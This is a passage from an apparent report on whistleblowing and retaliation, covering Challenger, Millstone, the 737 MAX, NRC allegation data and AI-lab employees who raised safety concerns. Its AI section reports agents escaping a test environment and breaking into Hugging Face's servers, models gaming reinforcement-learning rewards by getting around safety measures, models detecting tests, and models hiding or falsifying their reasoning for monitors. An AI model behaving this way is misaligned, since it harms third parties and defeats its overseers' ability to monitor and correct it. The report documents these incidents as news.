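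These studies cannot show that retaliation fails to deter people, because they did not include anyone it had deterred from reporting in the first place. Suppose that 100 people see wrongdoing, and the threat of retaliation silences 60 of them. The other 40, who are the least sensitive to the threat, report the wrongdoing, and managers punish 20 of them. If 18 of the 20 punished reporters and 18 of the 20 unpunished ones would report again, retaliation will appear to make no difference, even though the threat of it silenced most of the observers. People in the studies who had already suffered retaliation may also have felt that they had little left to lose.

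In the federal surveys, civil servants who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent mentioned futility almost three times as often as fear. This pattern may not hold in the most dangerous cases. Civil servants are hard to dismiss, and those surveyed were mostly describing waste and mismanagement. Masser and Brown's results suggest that threats have more effect when the wrongdoing is serious.

### Other witnesses

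An observer who knows that others saw the same wrongdoing may leave it to them to report it. Masser and Brown note that their results for seriousness and threat match earlier research on when bystanders step in during an emergency. At the Midwestern military base, too, people reported less when they assumed someone else would.

The formula shows how even people who care can stay silent when there are many other witnesses. Take the serious case with low dependence, where p × V is 24 and r × C is 6. Suppose one report is as good as several, and every other witness has a 20 percent chance of making one. With five other witnesses, there is a 33 percent chance that nobody else will report, so the expected benefit of the observer's own report falls to about 8, which is still above 6. With ten others, that chance is 11 percent and the benefit is less than 3, so she stays silent, and if all eleven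 witnesses reason this way, nobody reports.

Other witnesses can also make reporting easier. Several people who describe the same missing pressure test are more convincing than one, which raises p, and a manager will find it harder to punish them all. In the laboratory experiment by Mayer and colleagues, participants whose teammates had objected to the cheating were less afraid to mention it. The number of witnesses may therefore matter less than whether they know each other's views. Colleagues who keep their worries private make each witness more likely to assume that someone else will act, without making anyone less afraid to report.

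### Friends and superiors

Reporting a friend may damage the friendship even if managers don't retaliate. If that risk counts as 3, a person who would otherwise have reported the minor case stays silent, because 6 is less than 4 + 3. The person still reports the serious case with low dependence, because 24 is far more than 6 + 3. On this reasoning, friendship should protect minor wrongdoers more than serious ones.

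In a meta-analysis, Batolas and colleagues found that being psychologically close to the wrongdoer reduced average willingness to report by 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.46). If willingness follows a bell curve, about 68 percent of participants who judged a more distant colleague were more willing to report than the average participant who judged someone close.

Closeness in rank had the opposite effect (d = 0.34). That fits the formula, because a superior can punish a subordinate more easily, and managers may be less willing to act against the superior. The results for rank were consistent across experiments, but those for psychological closeness varied widely.

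The two effects may largely cancel out in practice, because people tend to befriend colleagues of their own rank. If the effects simply add together, participants would be only slightly less willing to report a friend at their own level than a superior they barely know (a d of −0.12), and few wrongdoers would be easy to report. Batolas and colleagues suggest that this dilemma could help explain why so many witnesses stay silent, but they call for further research on how the two kinds of closeness interact. Their meta-analysis also covers only intentions to report, and real friendships may inhibit people more than friendships described in a scenario.

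### When rewards leave employees uninformed

Employees can weigh the harm against the risk only if they know about the harm, and managers may respond to whistleblowing by sharing less information. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model of this by the accounting researchers Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee, who can then fix it or report it to a regulator. When rewards for reporting are moderate, the manager tells the employee, who usually fixes the defect. When rewards are very large, the employee is more likely to report it. The manager expects this and keeps the defect secret, so the number of reports falls.

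A simplified example shows the turning point. Suppose that, compared with keeping the defect secret, the company gains 30 if the employee fixes it and loses 70 if she reports it. The manager will share the information only if the chance of a report is below 30 percent:

| Reward | Chance that an informed employee reports | Company's expected gain from telling her | Reports per 100 defects | Fixed by employees per 100 defects |
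|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Moderate | 25% | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| Very large | 50% | −20 (manager keeps it secret) | 0 | 0 |

A related model suggests that managers may even avoid finding out about defects. In Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design*, a manager chooses an early-warning system before any defect appears. A manager who wants to maximize the firm's value chooses the most informative system possible if nobody can blow the whistle, but may choose a less informative one if whistleblowing is a real prospect.

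Both results are theoretical, and neither shows how large a reward would have to be to cause the problem. Zheng illustrates the danger with Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled information about its faulty devices. Employees struggled to piece together how bad the problems were. But Holmes had reasons for secrecy unrelated to rewards, since investors and patients would have left if they had known.

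Managers also cannot hide every defect. To keep the ventilator engineer from discovering the missing pressure test, the manufacturer would have to restrict records she needs for her work.

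## What happened to insiders who warned of disasters?

Insiders who warned of danger to many lives often failed to get anyone to act in time, and managers punished some of them. Official inquiries describe three such cases in detail: the space shuttle Challenger, the Millstone nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX. The cases can't show how often warnings fail or lead to retaliation, because warnings that work rarely lead to an inquiry. They do show that people who warn of future harm usually can't prove it will happen, so managers can reject a correct warning in good faith. Surveys of waste and theft mostly miss this problem.

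### Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch would be in freezing weather. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. Since 1982, NASA had classed them as parts with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, thought that cold would harden the rubber and slow the rings as they moved to close the gap. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

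Boisjoly's evidence was limited. On the coldest earlier launch, with the seals at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past some of them and left jet-black soot. Gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, though he thought that leak was smaller. When someone asked him to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the seals sprang back.

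The engineers warned their own managers, who at first agreed with them. That evening Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended in a teleconference that NASA not launch with the seals below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and the managers reversed the recommendation. NASA launched the next morning, a joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

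The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Waiting a few hours for warmer weather would have had little effect on NASA's schedule. A general rule against launching below 53°F would have disrupted it much more, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that it might prevent a launch until April. NASA therefore needed the freedom to launch in winter more than it needed to launch that morning.

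About ten engineers joined Thiokol's private discussion. Boisjoly recalled that none of them spoke in favor of launching, but that only he and Thompson vigorously opposed it. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay, but the NASA managers there told him it was not his concern.

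The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the dispute because a NASA manager decided not to tell them. William Lucas, who directed the NASA center in charge of the boosters, heard only that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and then resolved it. He told the Commission that he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers opposed the launch.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail. He gave way because, he said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Boisjoly felt he had done all he could and accepted that managers had the right to decide.

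The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly of Morton Thiokol objected to the launch in a teleconference with NASA. The Online Ethics Center credits McDonald with alerting the commission that investigated the disaster to the teleconference. Thiokol moved both men to lesser roles after they testified to the commission, rather than after their objections to the launch. It restored McDonald after members of Congress protested, and he went on to lead the redesign of the booster joints, but Boisjoly left the company.

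### Millstone

The Millstone dispute was easier to check because it was partly about rules the company had already broken. In 1995, engineer George Galatis and a citizens' group petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear plants in the United States. According to the NRC (1996), they alleged that Northeast Utilities had knowingly violated the operating license of one of its Millstone reactors, in Connecticut, for about 20 years.

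One issue was moving all the reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refueling. Fuel fresh from a reactor gives off a lot of heat, so the safety analysis assumed the company would wait a certain time before moving any. The NRC found in its *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* that the company had moved fuel sooner, without the proper engineering analysis and in "careless disregard" of the rules. Records could show whether the company had done this, but not how likely it was to cause an accident.

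Employees generally raised their concerns with the company first. An NRC case study describes an employee, whose name the agency removed, who wrote to a manager about the stored fuel and warned of going to the NRC next. The employee then went to the company's program for safety concerns and to the NRC. In a letter to a senator, the NRC's chairman said the agency's inspector general had found that regional staff already knew the company was unloading the whole core (NRC, 1995).

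The NRC fined Northeast Utilities $2.1 million, a record at the time, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that repairs and lost revenue during the reactor shutdown cost the company far more and nearly bankrupted it. Managers who wanted to avoid a shutdown had a reason to resist complaints, but the company eventually had to pay for years of neglected problems all at once.

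The NRC's 1996 order to the company, *EA-96-439*, cites the company's own reviews since 1991, which had found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns and failed to fix the problems. The order barred the reactors from restarting until the company had a plan to deal with both failings and an independent overseer to monitor it.

The findings on individual employees are mixed:

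- NRC investigators concluded that managers had harassed an engineer who found a safety system inoperable, and had passed him over for a job. Northeast Utilities denied breaking the rule that protects such employees.
- An independent team found enough evidence that the company had discriminated against three employees in 1993 and 1995, according to the NRC, but not enough in the case of three people dismissed in 1996.
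- In the *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999), the NRC says that its staff had at first thought discrimination probable in the 1996 dismissals and then reversed themselves.
- The company fired Donald Del Core, an instrument technician who had voiced safety concerns, in 1991 and later paid him a settlement, according to Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*.

The reversal shows how hard it can be to prove why somebody lost a job, even for investigators who can demand documents.

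The NRC inferred that many other employees had kept quiet from the large number of faults that came to light once inspectors looked. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that investigations by the owner, a contractor and the NRC all blamed fear of retaliation. Employees who did speak up made an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC. In a summary of its review, the NRC (1996) reported that the vast majority had little safety significance but a few turned out to matter. If 40 of the 42 were minor, a manager who dismissed them all would be right 95 percent of the time but could still miss the fault that caused an accident.

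The same review criticized the NRC itself because some of its staff treated allegations as a burden that kept them from more important work. An employee who went to the regulator after losing faith in the company's managers could therefore meet a similar attitude there.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. At least two employees had raised related concerns, though nobody whose warning is described here predicted this exact failure.

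HeraldNet's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max* reports that Curtis Ewbank, an engineer, tried and failed in 2014 to get Boeing to add synthetic airspeed, a system that would have cross-checked data from several sensors. AirInsight's *MAX Whistleblower Identifies Additional Issues with MAX* (2020) adds that he resigned in 2015 when his concerns were dismissed, and rejoined the company in 2018. When he recommended the safeguard, he could not have known which sensor would fail or whether anyone would die without it.

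A supervisor on Boeing's final assembly line emailed senior managers in June 2018, four months before the first crash. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation, quote his complaint about "schedule pressure" and report that, for the first time in his life, he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing airplane. He was certain that something was wrong on the assembly line. The crashes mainly exposed a flaw in the design, so he was right that the aircraft was dangerous but had not identified the main cause.

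Boeing would have had to pay for another system to address Ewbank's concerns and slow production to address the supervisor's. It did not add synthetic airspeed to the MAX, and it kept building the aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that Boeing either dismissed internal concerns about MCAS or did too little about them, according to AirInsight's (2020) summary.

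There is less evidence of retaliation here than at Millstone. Ewbank left because managers rejected his advice, and Boeing later rehired him. After the crashes, he gave his account to the FBI and House and Senate investigators. The Senate Commerce Committee says he and other insiders influenced a 2020 law that extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. Employees who warned about the MAX before the crashes had weaker protection than airline staff.

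The main evidence of what silent colleagues thought is a Boeing survey from November 2016, in which 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These are shares of everyone who answered, so they do not show how many people had seen a hazard and said nothing. But they suggest that fear was common two years before the first crash.

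### Counting warnings in the nuclear industry

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts every allegation it receives, including those that never become famous. An allegation is an unverified claim of wrongdoing or inadequacy in an activity the NRC regulates. The *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 records 261 allegations, compared with 268 in 2023. Over the previous five years, investigators had substantiated about 22 percent of the concerns about reactors. The rest were not necessarily false, because some were too vague to check.

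Discrimination, the NRC's term for retaliation against people who raise safety concerns, was the most common type of complaint. The NRC investigates only if the worker's account supports four points: the worker raised a safety concern, the employer took action against them, the managers responsible knew about the concern, and the concern was at least part of the reason for the action. In 2024, 41 percent of the discrimination complaints about reactors passed this test. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 complaints, but most of those that passed the test were still open. Of the few that had passed and were closed, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew.

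The NRC also lists the complaints that passed, site by site, in *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*. It lists 88 at operating reactors between January 2022 and June 2026, or about 20 a year. Twelve of them concerned the newly built reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

None of these figures is a retaliation rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many workers raised safety concerns, and most of them probably told a supervisor and never contacted the NRC. The number of complaints is also an imperfect measure of retaliation, since some workers suffer it without complaining and some complaints turn out to be wrong.

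The counts are more useful for spotting trouble at a particular plant. In 2024 the typical reactor site had three allegations from its own workers or anonymous sources, while Saint Lucie in Florida had 20. The NRC interviewed about 75 people in Saint Lucie's operations department and concluded that senior managers' behavior had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The plant's owner took corrective measures, and inspectors who returned in March 2025 found no new problems of this kind.

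Saint Lucie comes close to being a warning heeded without reprisal. Workers told the NRC about how managers treated people, inspectors confirmed what they said, and the company responded. But the workers were not warning of an imminent accident. Workers there also made six complaints of discrimination that year, though the NRC substantiated none of them.

Clearer examples of warnings that prevented a disaster are hard to find, partly because a prevented disaster leaves little evidence that the warning was right. If Thiokol had stood by its recommendation to delay the launch, NASA might have launched Challenger safely on a warmer day. No commission would have investigated, and some of the managers might still have believed that the engineers had delayed the flight for nothing.

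### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for patterns across many cases instead of studying a few in depth. Beri and Baker drew 30 whistleblowers at random from lists of notable cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an organization that supports whistleblowers. They recorded 58 details about each case from interviews, news reports and academic sources. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Fraud was the most common type of wrongdoing (23 percent), followed by safety violations (20 percent).

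Where the sources were unclear, Beri and Baker gave a range. The lower figure counts only the cases with clear evidence, and the upper one assumes that all the unclear cases would count too:

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Damage to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
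| Fear of retaliation before reporting | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Worry about social costs | 47–77% |
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| First report went outside the organization | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organization | At least 83% |

The ranges for fear and doubt are wide because the sources often didn't mention either one. Among the cases with a clear answer, 13 of 18 whistleblowers had feared retaliation and 12 of 17 had doubted that anyone would act. In the federal surveys, observers who stayed silent mentioned futility almost three times as often as fear. The difference may be because these whistleblowers had more to fear, but the two groups are not comparable, since everyone in Beri and Baker's sample reported despite any fear or doubt.

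The high share of moral motives might partly reflect what whistleblowers like to tell journalists. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by using several accounts of each case and comparing the whistleblower's incentives with those of other people. They also point to a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they stood to receive large rewards. Some whistleblowers also had other motives. At least a third of the 30 appeared to hold a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive, although only four used a procedure that could have paid them.

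Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organization, but nearly all eventually went to an outsider, as happened at Millstone. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. Beri and Baker think the number seeking anonymity is low largely because of their sample, since a named whistleblower makes a better news story.

The same problem affects the retaliation figure, because retaliation can make a case famous. The figure is far above the 36 percent rate described in the 2010 federal survey by people who were identified as having reported wrongdoing. Suppose that 1,000 people report wrongdoing and managers retaliate against 200 of them. If 6 percent of those 200 become well known, but 1 percent of the other 800 do, there will be 12 famous whistleblowers who suffered retaliation and 8 who did not. A researcher who studied only famous cases would find a retaliation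 rate of 60 percent, although the true rate was 20 percent.

Beri and Baker also acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose reports succeeded. It leaves out those who were ignored and those who never spoke up. The sample is also small, so even if the cases had been typical, a rate of about 60 percent would have had a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way. The study is useful for understanding what whistleblowers can go through in a prominent case, but not for estimating how likely an employee is to go through it.

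### Why future harm is easier to dispute

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, had weaker evidence than an employee who reports theft and can point to missing money. He had only a seal leak from an earlier launch at 53°F and his understanding of rubber. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, noted during the inquiry that Boisjoly could not have proved the seals would fail, because five of the joints held even on the day of the disaster.

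A warning can be right and still seem weak. The two boosters had six such joints. Suppose each had a 5 percent chance of failing in the cold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would fail, and perhaps kill the crew, would be about 26 percent. That risk is intolerable, yet about three out of four launches would go well. Each safe flight would make the next warning less convincing, although it would be little evidence that the joints were sound.

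Managers may sincerely doubt a whistleblower's prediction, which makes the warning easier to ignore. It is less clear whether their doubt also makes retaliation more likely. Near and Miceli expected managers to punish people more readily when a charge seems frivolous. But managers may have no need to punish anyone if they can overrule the warning, as they did with Ewbank and with Boisjoly the night before the Challenger launch. At Millstone, managers harassed an engineer whose findings forced the company to declare a safety system inoperable. Thiokol reassigned Boisjoly and McDonald only after they had told outsiders what happened. This pattern suggests that whistleblowers face more risk once their warnings are hard to dismiss, but it rests on very few cases.

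Clear rules can make a warning easier to prove. Galatis could compare what Millstone's owner did with what its license allowed, so he did not have to show that the plant would have an accident. Boisjoly had no such rule to cite. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of the flight, while the launch director later said he would have expected the criteria to include a 53-degree limit already. If they had, the engineers could have reported that NASA was about to break its own rule instead of arguing about how rubber behaves in the cold. But even a rule might not have stopped the launch. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985, after seals eroded on an earlier flight, and Mulloy had waived it six times in a row.

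## What has happened to AI employees who raised safety concerns?

Several employees of AI developers have lost their jobs after raising safety concerns. In these cases the company gave another reason, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Other employees resigned before they warned the public, or spoke to journalists anonymously. One senior researcher said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and there is no report that his employer punished him. Most of the well-known cases involve OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

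### OpenAI in 2024

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity, which was pay he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute. The paper advocates stronger whistleblower protection, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed at the time that the exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity. He said the company had never used it.

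An exit agreement of this kind differs from ordinary retaliation, which comes after a report and only if a manager decides to punish the whistleblower. The agreement set the penalty in advance and covered any criticism, whether or not the critic had seen wrongdoing. An employee who might have risked speaking up in the hope of avoiding reprisal could not expect to avoid a penalty written into a contract.

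OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. He had worked on keeping future superhuman AI under control. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written a memo calling the company's security too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to board members, and OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this. The stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked a safety planning document to three outside researchers. He said he had first checked the document for sensitive details, and that the company had told him the memo was also a major reason for firing him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

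In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. Whistleblower laws offered little help because most protect reports of illegal conduct, and the risks these employees feared were not illegal.

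The letter asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar employees from criticizing them over risks, and to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them to tolerate open criticism and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

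The next month, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that the company's agreements required employees to waive their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. The Commission's rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports, so the whistleblowers could cite an existing law, which people who warn about future AI systems usually can't. Their complaint concerned the restrictions on employees rather than a particular danger. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

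By then OpenAI had released most former employees from those terms and given up the power to cancel their vested equity. It published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. California's governor also asked a group of academics for advice on governing advanced AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to find out what AI developers don't disclose.

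### A dismissal and some resignations in early 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will decide for themselves whether it was. The same lack of evidence would make it hard for an employer that fired someone for real misconduct to show that it hadn't retaliated.

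The following month, researchers who worked on safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit and warned of the risks, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Because they left by choice, their departures are evidence of how worried they were, but not of retaliation.

### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately responded to a request for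 comment.

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that safety work at both companies is too weak for the competitive pressure around it. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. In his view, researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own to develop technology this powerful.

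He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. His evidence was mostly about incentives and how the models behave. He said, for instance, that they detect when someone is testing them. Like the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch, he was predicting a failure he couldn't demonstrate.

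Coxon forfeited his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because employees must stay for six before any of it vests. That loss makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. The loss wasn't retaliation, because he chose when to leave and Anthropic applied its normal rule. He was due to testify in October at a New York City Council hearing. The council's speaker, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered AI safeguards, had invited him. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that representatives of large AI companies would also appear.

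Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was right about what AI researchers believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

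This was a more specific admission than most of what Coxon had written, and Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he made it. There is no report of any reprisal. One likely reason is that he was not opposing his employer. Later in September he wrote, quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. An employee who repeats the chief executive's warning runs less risk than one who contradicts it. His case is little evidence of what would happen to a colleague who accused Anthropic of breaking a safety commitment.

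### The October dismissals at OpenAI

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

On October 1 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. On October 8 the three published a letter to the company's safety bodies denying wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their complaint that OpenAI's statements about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak".

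OpenAI said the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

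Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak said that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Talking to METR was his job, he said, and he received no further explanation.
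- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to human monitoring. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an error by OpenAI's IT staff had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

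The account of Wang's case and of what Balesni says OpenAI told him comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers. It argues that OpenAI contradicted itself by firing people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that committed AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

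The contradiction is less clear than the article suggests, because a company can invite evaluators in and still decide what its employees may show them. But OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three mishandled or which procedure they ignored, so outsiders can't check whether it enforced an ordinary rule.

Under the NRC's four-point test for complaints from nuclear workers, the main dispute would be over why OpenAI took action against the three. It certainly did take action, and managers probably knew the views of researchers who worked on safety full time. OpenAI may have had more than one reason, since a company can apply a genuine rule more strictly to employees whose opinions it dislikes. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material, and whether anyone had approved what these three did.

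If OpenAI proved its case against Wang, Balesni or Korbak, that would not prove its case against the other two. Wang's account is about an email and mentions no outside organization, while Balesni's and Korbak's accounts are about contacts that they regarded as part of their work.

Aschenbrenner's dismissal two years earlier was similar. In both disputes, OpenAI objected to how researchers had shared information with outsiders, and the researchers said that such contact was normal and that they had removed sensitive details. AI safety researchers often need to discuss their work with people at other organizations, so they have many chances to break a confidentiality rule, or to give a hostile manager grounds to say they did.

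### Anonymous sources in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, but that number is not a count of worried employees, because some of the people quoted on the subject were outside the companies.

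According to these sources, the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models are better at cheating to get the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The sources also said that the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them.

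Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

Neither company disputed the account in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

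Readers can't check what the anonymous sources saw or whether they had grievances. But two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one, and public evidence supports part of their account. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

### Which cases are whistleblowing?

A warning about AI is whistleblowing only if a current or former member discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. Many of these cases fit only in part:

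| Case | Route | Alleged stakes | Whistleblowing? | Documented reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Internal objection | Theft of AI secrets | Probably | Warning and dismissal; reason disputed |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Resignation with a warning | Dangers of advanced AI; silencing of critics | Yes, about the exit terms | Threat to $2 million in equity, later dropped |
| "Right to Warn" signatories, 2024 | Public warning, some while employed | Up to human extinction | Yes, about silencing | None reported |
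| Securities complaint, 2024 | Confidential report | Silencing of staff | Yes | None reported |
| OpenAI safety executive, January 2026 | Internal objection | Harm to children | Unclear | Dismissal; reason disputed |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Resignation with a warning | Human extinction | Arguably | None reported |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Public warning while employed | Human extinction | No | None reported |
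| Robinson, by October 2026 | Resignation with a warning | Poor safety culture | Probably | None reported |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | Internal objection, then a public letter | AI that humans cannot monitor | The letter, yes; earlier acts unclear | Dismissal; reason disputed |
| Axios sources, November 2026 | Anonymous press contact | Loss of control over AI | Some of them | None reported |

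Whether Coxon's case counts as whistleblowing depends on the word "illegitimate". He argued, without alleging a crime or revealing a hidden act, that private companies have no right to make this decision alone. That is close to Near and Miceli's idea of a practice that society does not accept as within the organization's authority. Someone who thinks the companies do have that authority would call his resignation a policy protest.

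Hubinger described the same danger but defended his employer's conduct, so he was not accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Mills's sources who said executives were ignoring severe risks came closer to whistleblowing than those who only described a technical problem.

The three fired researchers say they were doing their jobs when they talked to outsiders. This could still count as whistleblowing, since the definition includes auditors whose job obliges them to report, depending on whether the researchers disclosed something they thought was wrong. Their October letter made an accusation, but OpenAI had already fired them, so the firings cannot be retaliation for the letter.

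The dismissals all followed internal objections or contacts that the employees considered part of their work. This seems to conflict with research linking external reporting to harsher retaliation, but many of the people who warned the public had already resigned, so they couldn't be fired, and others stayed anonymous. The pattern may therefore reflect how carefully people chose when to speak rather than the safety of public criticism.

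### Legal protection

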